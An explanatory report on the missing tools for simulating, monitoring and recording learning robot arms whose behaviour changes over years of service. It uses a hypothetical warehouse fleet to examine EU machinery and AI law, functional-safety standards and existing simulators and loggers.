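# Simulating and Monitoring Learning Robots over Their Working Lives: The Missing Tools

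## Learning robots that change after approval, and how robots are tested today

A learning robot's movements come at least partly from a program, called the policy, that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. The policy turns readings from cameras, force sensors and joint encoders into motor commands. Manufacturers test learning robots before selling them, like other industrial machines, and the results apply to the version tested. A robot's behaviour can change afterwards because the manufacturer may release a new policy, the robot may keep learning from its own work, its gears and sensors wear, and its surroundings change. The term "evolving behaviour" covers changes from any of these causes.

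In September 2025, Paul Yu, a safety engineer at the testing company Intertek, described the resulting problem in *When Machines Learn*, a short article on the new EU rules for machinery and AI. He wrote that the infrastructure for simulating an AI system's behaviour, and for monitoring it as it evolves, "is still emerging", even where engineers have settled what they need to test. He called this a tooling gap and also described a skills gap, since traditional safety teams may have little experience in validating models or analysing biased data. This is the judgement of a practitioner who works on standards committees for service robots and machinery safety, but his article contains no inventory of tools or survey of engineers, and his employer sells testing. Whether he is right depends on which tools exist and how well they work on a machine that stays in service for years.

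A hypothetical warehouse illustrates the scale. It has 50 robot arms that pick and pack goods for 16 hours a day. All of them run the same policy and send data back to the maker, which makes them a fleet. The maker updates the policy every month for five years. Meanwhile, the gearboxes wear and suppliers change their packaging, say from matt cardboard to glossy film. If the arms work every day, each one runs for 29,200 hours over the five years and the fleet runs for 1.46 million, with 60 updates. The fleet runs for roughly 24,000 arm-hours between updates.

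### Frozen, updated and learning policies

In the simplest case, nobody changes the software after the sale. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), call this practice train-then-fix. Engineers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance has fallen far enough. Their examples include controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in fusion research. They argue that train-then-fix succeeded in its famous cases because the surroundings stayed the same, because engineers could simulate them accurately, or because the deployment was short or narrow. Five years in a warehouse meets none of these conditions. Even if the numbers in the policy stay the same, it can produce a grasp that no tester saw because glossy film reflects the ceiling lights.

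Periodic updates change a robot's behaviour in steps. Each step has a date and a version number, so an engineer can in principle compare the new policy with the old one before any robot runs it. In an article for Intertek, Yu worries about how a company logs, verifies and controls every version so that no update disturbs the safety logic unnoticed. A month between updates is comfortable for this work, but much shorter intervals are possible. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, whose developers take 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. A robot arm updated on that schedule would go through at least 360 versions in a 30-day month, more than any person could review one by one.

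A policy can also learn on the robot itself. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human-shaped robots that improve after deployment, reports that most current systems still run frozen policies, but it also describes several experiments in which robots learned in the real world. In DayDreamer, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk from scratch in about an hour, then adapted to pushes within ten minutes. In HIL-SERL, robot arms reached 100% success on dexterous tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training with a human operator correcting them; without the corrections, success dropped to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations. These experiments lasted hours, so they are weak evidence about years of service, but they show that a policy can change a great deal within a single shift. If fifty arms each learned in a different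 part of a warehouse, they would end up with fifty different policies, and an engineer who tested one arm would learn little about the other 49.

The example fleet mixes the cases. Its policy changes monthly and stays frozen in between, while the gearboxes and the packaging keep changing throughout.

### Sources of change and the parts they reach

Nguyen and colleagues trace the need for change to four sources:

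- The world changes: new objects, new tasks, users who want something else.
- The robot changes, through wear, sensor drift, maintenance and replaced parts.
- Knowledge changes, so that the general-purpose models behind perception and planning go out of date.
- The intelligence that people require of the robot changes, because long service calls for new skills and for correcting old mistakes.

Of the items on this list, new packaging and worn gears alter what an arm does even if its software stays the same. Outdated knowledge and rising demands are reasons to change the software, and they affect behaviour only once an update arrives or the robot learns. Refusing every update would therefore not be enough to keep a fleet's behaviour constant, because packaging would still change and gears would still wear.

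Behdin and colleagues classify the sources of change differently. They count ageing hardware as a change in the environment, along with seasons and markets. They also include the robot's own actions, which are missing from the other list and alter what the robot will encounter later. For example, if an arm starts stacking cartons in a new way, the next arm has to handle a new kind of stack. Testers cannot record that situation beforehand, because it does not exist until the new policy is in use.

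To say what exactly has changed, Nguyen and colleagues describe a deployed robot as a bundle of five parts:

$$s_\tau = (\pi_\tau, \Phi_\tau, \mathcal{M}_\tau, \mathcal{W}_\tau, \mathcal{B}_\tau)$$

Here, $\pi$ is the policy. $\Phi$ is perception, the networks that estimate the carton's position from a camera image. $\mathcal{M}$ is memory, which includes stored skills, past experience and any world model (a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next, given its actions). $\mathcal{W}$ is the workflow, the planning that splits "pack this order" into separate movements. $\mathcal{B}$ is the software's representation of the body, including its geometry, its calibration and the state of its sensors and motors. The survey is about humanoids, but the same description fits a warehouse arm because no part of it requires legs.

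The subscript $\tau$ counts updates. Between two updates the robot runs a fast loop, with cycles of milliseconds to seconds, in which all five parts stay fixed and the policy picks an action from the current readings: $a_t = \pi_\tau(x_t)$. A slow loop, with cycles of hours to months, changes the parts themselves:

$$s_{\tau+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_\tau, e_\tau, \theta_\tau)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the experience gathered since the last update, $\mathcal{E}$ is the procedure that turns it into a new version, and $\theta_\tau$ holds the settings of that procedure, which can also change, though even more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues require $s_\tau$ to be in a safe set at every $\tau$. Testing before sale can show this for $s_0$, but the example fleet then passes through sixty more states.

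The parts also depend on one another. A new skill in memory may need a new policy to carry it out, so an engineer who approves each part separately can still get a bad combination. The body is especially difficult because a gearbox wears every day, but the body's description, $\mathcal{B}$, changes only when a person or program recalibrates the arm. Nguyen and colleagues treat this lag as a separate risk, because a check run in a simulator that contains the old body is only as good as that old description.

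Their term "self-evolution" is narrower than "evolving behaviour". It covers only lasting changes that come from the robot's own experience and that the robot has some means of initiating itself. It excludes wear and most updates that the manufacturer's engineers write and send out, although either can make an arm swing closer to a worker than it did when the robot was approved. The EU Machinery Regulation uses a similar phrase, "self-evolving behaviour", as a legal category with duties attached.

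### The ordinary validation pipeline

A validation pipeline is the sequence of analyses, simulations and physical tests that a machine passes before release. For an industrial arm, the beginning and end of the sequence come from safety practice, and the middle comes from robotics software testing.

It begins with a risk assessment. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance for inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes the process under the 2012 edition of the American robot standard. Before commissioning, a team lists the tasks, the hazards of each task and the resulting risks, then chooses a measure against each risk. Two identical robots in one plant need separate assessments because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. The process assumes that the team can list the tasks and motions in advance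 and that the list stays accurate. Changes to the application can undermine that assumption. In the latest revision of the international counterpart, ISO 10218-2, ISO (2025) emphasizes the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the machinery. New packaging changes the workpieces, and if a learned policy counts as a task program, every monthly update changes the program. OSHA tells employers to review the assessment when the application changes, but they can do so only if someone notices the change.

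Component tests come next. The most important are tests of the safety functions, those whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes near. An engineer repeatedly interrupts a light curtain and checks that the arm stops each time. Yu notes in his Intertek article that the usual standards for such parts, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, call for defined, traceable and repeatable behaviour. Two months earlier, his *Bridging the gap between traditional mechanical design and modern machine behaviour* (Intertek, 2025) had made the same complaint about models that adjust themselves on live data.

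Many engineers would build the warehouse with no learned components in the light curtain or the stop circuit, so that the arm still stops however often the policy changes. This removes much of the danger. Some remains because the arm's stopping distance depends on its speed, its load and the condition of its brakes and gears, all of which can change while the safety function stays fixed. OSHA therefore has employers recheck stopping performance and safety distances after installation.

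*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) sets out four stages of drone testing, and the same order works for robot arms: software in a simulator, real electronics connected to a simulator, real flights under controlled conditions, and trials in the open. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) describes the software-only stage for a group of rovers. A simulation intercepts the commands meant for the wheel motors and returns the feedback that the missing hardware would have given. The test is only as reliable as the simulated motors are accurate. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behaviour in a simulator and in the world. Behdin and colleagues list wear among its causes, along with friction and mass that engineers cannot model precisely. A simulator that matched an arm in the first month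 can therefore be wrong about the same arm by the fortieth, even if no one has changed the code.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller and onboard computer to a simulated environment. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) places the technique between simulation and experiment because it uses both. It catches faults that pure software simulation misses, such as an onboard computer that is too slow to run the policy. Engineers usually assume that the unit on the bench represents every unit in the field. That is reasonable for fifty new controllers, but less so after three years, when the fifty in the field have had much harder use than the one on the bench.

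Physical tests come after that. For arms that may touch people, OSHA's guidance calls for measuring the pressure and force of each foreseeable contact before factory acceptance, and comparing the results with the limit for that part of the body. The measurements hold for the speeds, postures and grippers tested. Under a later policy, the robot may reach for the same carton from the other side and hit a person's shoulder, when the testers had measured contact with a hand.

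Site acceptance is the last test before start-up. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, confirms that the robot works with the site's power, interfaces and environment, and the user verifies the result. After start-up, the employer inspects the robot. OSHA recommends periodic tests to verify that conditions of use are "unchanged from the original installation". It also recommends checksums of the safety settings. A checksum is a short number computed from the stored settings, and it changes if anyone alters them.

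These checks test whether a machine has changed, so they suit one that is supposed to stay the same. On the example fleet, a checksum that covers only the safety settings could match through all sixty updates even though the arms move differently every month. A checksum that also covers the policy would differ every month by design, and someone would still have to find out whether the difference matters.

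The testing pipeline ends at release. The maker could run the whole sequence again for each monthly update, but if it took four weeks, testing would fill nearly the whole five years and would still not cover the wear and new packaging that appear between updates. Robots without learned software also have this problem. OSHA notes that even an ordinary robot moves predictably only if the workpiece and the environment are held constant, and that operating programs do not account for the cumulative failure of mechanical parts. Conventional plants tolerate this because their programs are fixed and their engineers can read them, but a learned policy that is updated every month has neither advantage.

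### What a lifetime toolchain would have to do

The steps that assume sameness suggest what is missing. For the 50 arms, a maker would need at least these functions:

- Lifetime simulation, which runs the robot, its learning process, its wear and its changing surroundings over months or years of simulated use. With it the maker could ask, before the first sale, how the policy copes with a gearbox that has 15,000 hours behind it. How to score a machine over such a period is a problem of its own.
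- Runtime monitoring: software that watches an arm while it works and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response, within the fast loop if someone is standing close by.
- Drift detection. Drift is a lasting change in inputs, body or performance compared with the conditions under which engineers validated the robot. One failed grasp is a matter for the runtime monitor. A failure rate that creeps up over six weeks, on the eight oldest arms only, is drift.
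- Update testing, to find regressions, meaning things the arm did correctly before an update and does wrongly after it. The maker can run a new version on live sensor data without letting it move the arm (a shadow run), or give it to a few arms first and to the rest only if those perform well (a staged release).
- Rollback, the return to an earlier version known to work. The five-part description shows a complication here. The maker can restore last year's policy but not last year's gearbox, so "known to work" has a date on it, and restoring the policy without the matching perception or calibration may produce a combination that nobody has ever tested.
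- A record that links each behaviour to a version.

Everything else on the list depends on that record. In Intertek's *Responsible Robotics* (2025), Yu asks when a machine has changed "enough" to need fresh approval, and expects the question to remain hard to manage without clearer standards or digital tools that track versions and behaviour over time. Nguyen and colleagues find no agreed way to audit such a change afterwards, because an audit requires a record of what changed and how the change affected the robot. That record needs more than the policy's version number. Suppose arm 17 drops a heavy carton in month 31. To tell whether a regression or a worn gear was the cause, an investigator needs to know which policy and perception model the arm was running, when it was last calibrated, how many hours its gearbox had run, and whether the carton came in the old packaging or the new.

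## What laws and standards require once a machine can change

If the maker of the 50 warehouse arms sells them in Europe, the main law on their safety is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The Official Journal first printed the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

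The regulation contains few technical instructions. Its Annex III lists "essential health and safety requirements" that the maker must show the machine meets, and technical standards supply the details. If the maker follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed for this purpose, the machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, calls this meta-regulation, because legislators regulate how companies check themselves and leave the technical solution to the companies. An inspector who wants to know how the arms will behave in their fourth year therefore depends on what the maker had to show about their future behaviour, and on whether any law or standard specifies a test for it.

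### Future behaviour in the risk assessment

In Recital 32, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, the European Union asks makers to assess software updates that they already foresee when they sell the machine, along with risks that may arise later from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The binding text in Annex III is narrower. It requires the risk assessment to include lifecycle hazards that the maker can foresee at the time of sale as an intended evolution of "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". This sentence of the annex does not mention ordinary software updates.

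Much of what happens to the example fleet falls outside that sentence. The maker knows at the time of sale that it will send out sixty updates, but it cannot know how the fortieth policy will grasp a packaging film that does not exist yet. It can foresee that the gearboxes will wear, but wear is not an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. Wear falls instead under a more general requirement that protective measures must aim to eliminate any risk "throughout the foreseeable lifetime" of the machine.

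Neither requirement specifies a simulation, a test length or a number of future versions to examine. The European Union requires a technical file under Annex IV, with reports of the maker's tests. For autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the "development, testing and validation processes used". The maker can choose its own method as long as it documents it.

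The requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but if an objective cannot be met with the current state of the art, the maker must design the machine to come as close to it as possible. A maker without a usable lifetime simulator could rely on this exception and submit tests of the first version with a written argument about the later ones. The annex does not settle whether that is enough, and an authority could reply that a maker who cannot assess a later version should not plan to install it.

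### Which learned parts need outside approval

The makers of most machines may assess conformity alone, but for the categories in Part A of Annex I, a notified body must take part. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. The two categories that concern learning are safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" and machinery with such systems built in, "in respect only of those systems". The European Union justifies the stricter treatment in recital 54 by citing the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, which might make harm more likely and more severe.

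If the light curtain and stop circuit contain no learned components, these entries do not cover the packing policy, because packing cartons is not a safety function. Unless the arm belongs to another listed category, its maker can do the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal production control. The packing policy, which changes more than any other part of the machine, can then reach the market without outside examination, and so can its sixty later versions.

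Suppose instead that a camera and a neural network detect people and stop the arm, and that the network keeps learning. The European Union lets the maker choose among three procedures. Under one of them, type-examination, the notified body studies the technical file and tests a specimen that represents the planned production. Its certificate lasts at most five years. The maker must report every modification of the approved type that may affect conformity, and get additional approval for each. If the network were updated monthly and every update might affect conformity, the maker would need sixty additional approvals in five years.

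Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and supervises the maker's quality system, including its techniques for verifying designs. This looks more practical for frequent updates, since the procedure can stay the same while the versions change. But the safety of the fortieth version depends on how good the maker's own tests are. The third procedure, unit verification, involves examining each machine individually. It would suit arms that each learned something different, but fifty arms would need fifty examinations.

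### Whether a frozen model counts as "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A narrow reading covers only systems that can still learn in service, while a broad reading also includes networks that engineers trained and froze before installing them. Most learned components in use are of this second kind, so the number of makers who need a notified body depends on which reading applies.

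Pierrick Balaire, a business director at Intertek, defends the broad reading in an article on the website of Cristal Standards (2025). He argues that what a system can do matters more under the law than when it learned to do it. A frozen network still reacts to patterns that nobody programmed, and he attributes its unpredictability to the training itself. He would therefore include pre-trained classifiers and policies frozen after reinforcement learning. He appeals to "expert interpretations" but names no expert, court or authority, and Intertek sells the assessments that the broad reading would make compulsory.

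The wording gives some support to both readings. Two of the reasons in recital 54, data dependency and opacity, apply as much to a frozen network as to one that is still learning. Recital 55, however, exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first half of this description because it cannot learn in service, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because engineers trained it and did not write its rules. Other passages favour the narrow reading. Annex III mentions a "learning phase" and an evolution during the machine's lifecycle, and recital 12 describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions. Mahler likewise treats the phrase as a label for self-learning machines.

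The narrow reading fits the wording better, since "self-evolving" is an odd description of a network whose numbers stay fixed until an engineer replaces them, but the broad reading fits the stated reasons better. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer. The example fleet is even harder to classify, because the maker retrains its policy on data from the arms, but a person decides when to send each update.

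The dispute may matter less for frozen networks that detect people. Protective devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I whether or not they learn. The European Union lets the maker of a Part B product assess it alone only if the design follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until some are, the maker of a learned person detector will probably need a notified body, whichever reading of the law is correct.

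### Limits on learning and records of change

Annex III restricts what a machine may learn. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. For autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour, the European Union also requires that the control system keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space" and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. The wording does not limit these requirements to systems "ensuring safety functions", so they apply to a self-evolving packing policy even if no notified body examines it.

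An engineer can test a movement space by setting joint limits and checking that the arm never exceeds them. A task is harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether packing glossy film is the same task as packing matt cardboard. Mahler adds that the user often decides what a robot does and where, that these decisions change, and that a new arm or a software update may require wider limits. He expects future standards to resolve this. He also warns that learned behaviour might go beyond what the original risk assessment covered, and the safety certification depends on that assessment.

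The regulation also obliges makers to provide for several records.

| Record | Contents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Log of safety software | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale or first use | Five years after each upload |
| Decision data, for autonomous self-evolving machinery | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
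| Evidence of software changes | Interventions in the installed software, and modifications of it or its configuration | No period given |
| Technical file | Risk assessment, test reports and design documents | At least ten years after the machine goes on the market or into service |

These records would only partly explain why arm 17 dropped the carton in month 31. An investigator who suspected an update from month 14 would still have the five-year log, but it would list only safety software, which may not include the packing policy. The evidence of software changes, if the maker had kept it, would show that somebody had replaced the policy. The maker could have deleted month 14's decision data in month 26. None of the records has to include the hours on the gearbox, the date of the last calibration or the type of packaging.

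The five-year log and the one-year data are also kept "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Mahler points out that the same data would help to establish who is liable after an accident, but that access for this purpose could be difficult. The restriction also suits drift detection poorly, because someone must analyse data continuously, without waiting for a request. A maker can collect other data for this, but these sections do not require it to.

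### When an update makes a new machine

Yu's question of when a machine has changed "enough" to need fresh approval has a legal answer for machines already in service: when the change is a "substantial modification". The European Union defines this by conditions that must all hold:

- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
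- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Private users who alter their own machines are exempt.

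If the warehouse owner retrains the arms with outside help and doubles their speed, so that they need another scanner and new logic in the safety controller, this would probably be a substantial modification, and the owner would legally become the manufacturer. The maker's monthly update would not be a substantial modification if the maker planned it, even if it also doubled the arms' speed. Wear and new packaging fall outside the definition because nobody modifies the machine in either case.

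How much the definition covers depends largely on what "foreseen or planned" means. If the maker only has to foresee that updates will come, one sentence in the manual could keep every later version out of the definition. If the maker must have foreseen what a particular update would do, an update with an unexpected side effect could still fall within it. The second interpretation fits better with recital 32, where the European Union expects the original risk assessment to address foreseen updates. There seems to be little reason to exempt a planned change from a new assessment if nobody assessed it originally.

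Even on this stricter interpretation, the last condition sets an odd threshold, because it depends on what protective equipment the machine needs. If an update makes the arms drop twice as many cartons but the existing fence is still enough to protect people, the law does not count the update as a substantial modification, even though the arms' behaviour has changed considerably.

Other duties continue after the sale. A maker with reason to believe that a machine does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if it presents a risk. The maker must also test samples where the risks make it appropriate, and keep a register of complaints if necessary. Most of these duties depend on somebody first noticing a problem, and slow drift may go unnoticed unless the maker is already looking for it.

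### The 2026 amendment

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, which is called post-market monitoring. When Mahler wrote in 2024, the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to learned safety components alongside the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this arrangement by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to products under those in Section B, and the other duties have to come through the law for the sector. Recital 42 gives overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act as a reason for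 the move and includes a promise of a consistent level of protection.

To keep that promise, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for such systems and its articles on quality management (Article 17), log keeping (Article 19), post-market monitoring (Article 72) and serious incident reporting (Article 73). They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the AI Act's main high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in the products that remain in Section A.

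Until then, the existing Annex III applies. Makers may also use harmonised standards or common specifications written for the AI Act to show that a high-risk AI system meets the machinery requirements. Under this arrangement, for up to eighteen months, from January 2027 to August 2028, a maker could sell arms with a learned safety component and have no duty under either law to run a post-market monitoring system for it. Whether the later rules will apply to arms sold in that period depends on the transitional terms of the delegated acts. EUROGIP similarly cautions that the effect of the whole reform will depend on what the acts contain.

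Mahler noted that the Machinery Regulation requires one year of decision data, whereas the AI Act requires event logs for at least six months. These differences will have to be resolved. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this gives providers more flexibility to design a system that suits their organisation, but it also makes it less likely that two robot makers will collect comparable data.

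The new duties will probably not apply to the packing policy. They cover AI that is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine, and that counts as high-risk under the AI Act. It can count as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. Under recital 7 of the amendment, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation are not safety components. A learned person detector could be covered, but if its network is frozen, this may depend on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". The dispute therefore affects who must monitor a machine after the sale as well as who needs a notified body before it.

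### What functional-safety standards assume

Three standards govern most electronic safety functions on machines. IEC 61508 is the general one, and ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 apply similar ideas to machinery. They treat hardware and software differently. For hardware, they set limits on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A stop function at performance level d, a common level for industrial robots, must satisfy

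$$10^{-7} \le \mathrm{PFH} < 10^{-6}$$

or better, which testing alone could confirm only after millions of failure-free hours. Engineers calculate the figure from data on the components and the structure of the circuit.

Such calculations can include wear. ISO 13849 uses a quantity called $B_{10D}$, the number of operations after which 10% of components of a given type have failed dangerously. If a component operates $n_{op}$ times a year, engineers should replace it after

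$$T_{10D} = \frac{B_{10D}}{n_{op}}$$

years. Suppose a relay in the stop circuit has a $B_{10D}$ of two million operations and switches 100 times an hour. On the warehouse's schedule of 5,840 hours a year, it switches 584,000 times and reaches its limit after about 3.4 years, well before the fleet retires. The formula works because relays of one type, under similar loads, wear out in similar ways. Engineers have no comparable figure for a learned policy.

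For software, the standards rely on a disciplined process instead of a failure rate. Engineers write a specification, review and test the code against it, and control every later modification. Before changing a safety program, they analyse which parts the change will affect, and afterwards they verify those parts again. This process assumes that the program does the same thing in the same situation, that a fault remains until somebody removes it, and that engineers can trace the effects of a change. A frozen network can satisfy the first two assumptions. Retraining undermines the third because it may change every number in the network, leaving no unaffected part whose earlier tests still count. If the network learns in service, the first assumption fails too.

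At the three highest of its four safety integrity levels, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software while running. Both entries reflect a preference for software that stays as its engineers tested it, though neither is specifically about learned policies.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals directly with AI and sorts it into three classes: technology that existing functional-safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no adequate measures are known. It also distinguishes three roles for AI, which can perform a safety function, influence one only indirectly, or be completely separated from it. The packing policy would have the second role if it can affect the stopping distance and the third if it can't. As a technical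 report, TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, but ISO and IEC were still preparing it in 2025.

The robot standards deal more directly with the machine. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in its first part and their applications in its second. It sets requirements for individual safety functions and incorporates the earlier guidance on contact between robots and people, so engineers have specific things to test on an installed arm. ISO 25785-1 is intended for robots that must actively balance, including two-legged ones. Cutting the power to these robots can make them fall. ISO was still drafting the standard in 2025.

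### Planned changes in medicine, aviation and road transport

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before they are made. The manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, provided that each one passes the tests in the protocol. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

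A similar plan for the warehouse might allow monthly retraining on new packaging, within fixed limits on speed and force, if each version passed the same grasping and stopping tests. It would not cover a new gripper or a new kind of task. Under the Machinery Regulation, a planned update is also not a substantial modification, but the definition does not require an outside body to have approved the tests. Article 43 of the AI Act is closer to the American rule. If a system keeps learning, changes that its provider defined in the initial assessment and documented are not substantial modifications. The 2026 amendment does not include Article 43 among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect.

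European aviation has been stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, not models that keep learning in operation. Freezing a model makes the approved version easier to define, but it does not remove drift.

Under UN Regulation No. 156, carmakers must operate a management system for software updates and check whether each update affects functions covered by the vehicle's approval. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving go further than the machinery texts in naming methods. They combine simulation, track tests, tests on public roads and an audit of the maker's safety processes with in-service monitoring and reporting. The maker collects data from vehicles in use and reports safety-relevant events to the authorities, who can compare them with the claims made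 at approval. This approach suits road vehicles because many similar ones share the same roads and traffic rules. Fifty robot arms in one warehouse would produce far fewer comparable events, and their maker would first have to decide which events to count.

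## The tools that exist and what engineers say about them

The Machinery Regulation leaves the method of testing to the maker, so the maker of the 50 arms has to assemble its own set of tools. Many are available, often for free, but most do a single job, such as simulating an arm or storing a trained model, so the maker has to connect them.

ROS, the Robot Operating System, often provides the connection. It is a framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot's program as a set of separate processes, called nodes, which exchange messages mainly over named channels called topics. On a packing arm, one node could publish camera images on one topic, and the policy could read them and publish motor commands on another. Other nodes can read the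 same topics, so an engineer can add a recorder or a monitor without rewriting the policy.

### Simulators and test scenes

Three widely used simulators for robot arms are Gazebo, MuJoCo and Isaac Sim. Gazebo is open source and works closely with ROS. MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine from Google DeepMind, simulates contact between objects well. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim produces realistic camera images, and the related Isaac Lab trains policies on thousands of simulated robots in parallel. At each small time step, all three simulators take the policy's motor commands, calculate the resulting forces and positions, and return the readings that the sensors would give. The maker could run the fortieth policy through ten thousand picks in such a simulator before any real arm ran it.

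None of the three calculates by itself how fast a gearbox wears. An engineer can imitate a worn one by raising the friction in a simulated joint, but has to get the number from somewhere else. Simulating one arm's 29,200 working hours at normal speed would also take 3.3 years without a pause. Running copies in parallel helps an engineer simulate many separate shifts, but it does not shorten the simulation of a single arm's life, because the state of the gearbox and the policy in month 30 depends on what happened in month 29.

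Engineers also have to build the scenes. Scenic, an open-source language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets them describe a range of scenes, such as a carton anywhere within 20 cm of the belt's centre, and draws random examples from it. *EmbodiedStudio* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) automates more of the work. Its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, produces the scene, the task, the robot's behaviour and the scoring rules, then tests them in simulation and corrects them. Zhao and Yang built it because generated scenes often look plausible but do not support the task, and generated scoring programs often do not check the task's conditions correctly. Safety engineers worry more about faulty scoring because it can let a bad policy pass.

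Zhao and Yang also freeze each revision of an environment so that engineers can repeat a test exactly. The warehouse would need this for its sixty updates, because if the test changes along with the policy, nobody can tell which change caused a lower score. But a frozen scene full of matt cardboard stops representing the warehouse once the glossy film arrives, so the maker needs a fixed set of scenes for comparing updates and another set that grows to cover new conditions.

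Automated tests can also run on real robots. *AutoEval* (2025) introduced a system that evaluates manipulation policies around the clock with little human help, and its results closely matched those of human-run evaluations. Researchers can submit a policy online to either of its two public test cells and receive a report. These cells cover common research tasks, not carton packing, but a maker could build its own cell and test each monthly version overnight. The arm in that cell would have to represent all fifty, including those with much older gearboxes.

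### Recording and replay

The standard recorder for ROS is rosbag. An engineer chooses which topics to record, and rosbag stores their messages with arrival times and can play them back. In ROS 2, the current generation, it writes by default to an open file format called MCAP. Foxglove, which developed MCAP, sells a viewer that shows camera images beside joint positions and other signals.

The difficulty is the volume of data. Suppose each warehouse arm has four cameras and compresses the video from each to 5 Mbit/s:

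$$4 \times 5\ \text{Mbit/s} = 20\ \text{Mbit/s} = 2.5\ \text{MB/s} = 9\ \text{GB per robot-hour}$$

$$50\ \text{arms} \times 16\ \text{h} \times 30\ \text{days} \times 9\ \text{GB} = 216{,}000\ \text{GB} = 216\ \text{TB per month}$$

Over five years this comes to about 13,000 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $4,320 in the first month and about $259,000 in the sixtieth, for a total of $7.9 million. The warehouse would also need to upload at a steady 1,000 Mbit/s while all the arms are working.

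Even this recording would be incomplete. An uncompressed high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 1,500 Mbit/s, so compressing the video to 5 Mbit/s keeps about one three-hundredth of the data. If the policy works on uncompressed images, a new version run on the stored video gets slightly different inputs from those the arm had, and that alone may make it act differently.

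Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Data Factory*, express the general problem in a formula. If $\Xi(t)$ is the complete state of the robot, the objects, the surroundings and any people at time $t$, then the recorded experience is

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\mathcal{O}(\Xi(t))\}_{t=t_0}^{t_f}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is everything that sensors and human annotators observe. If $\mathcal{O}$ leaves something out, an investigator may have no way to recover it. The authors add that a failed attempt can be a high-quality record if it shows the cause and the outcome clearly.

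A maker would probably keep the joint data and discard most of the video. Position, speed and torque for an arm's seven joints, stored as four-byte numbers 1,000 times a second, take up only 0.3 GB an hour, or about 7 TB a month for the fleet. The joint data could show that arm 17's gearbox was getting stiffer before the arm dropped its carton, but not what the carton was wrapped in.

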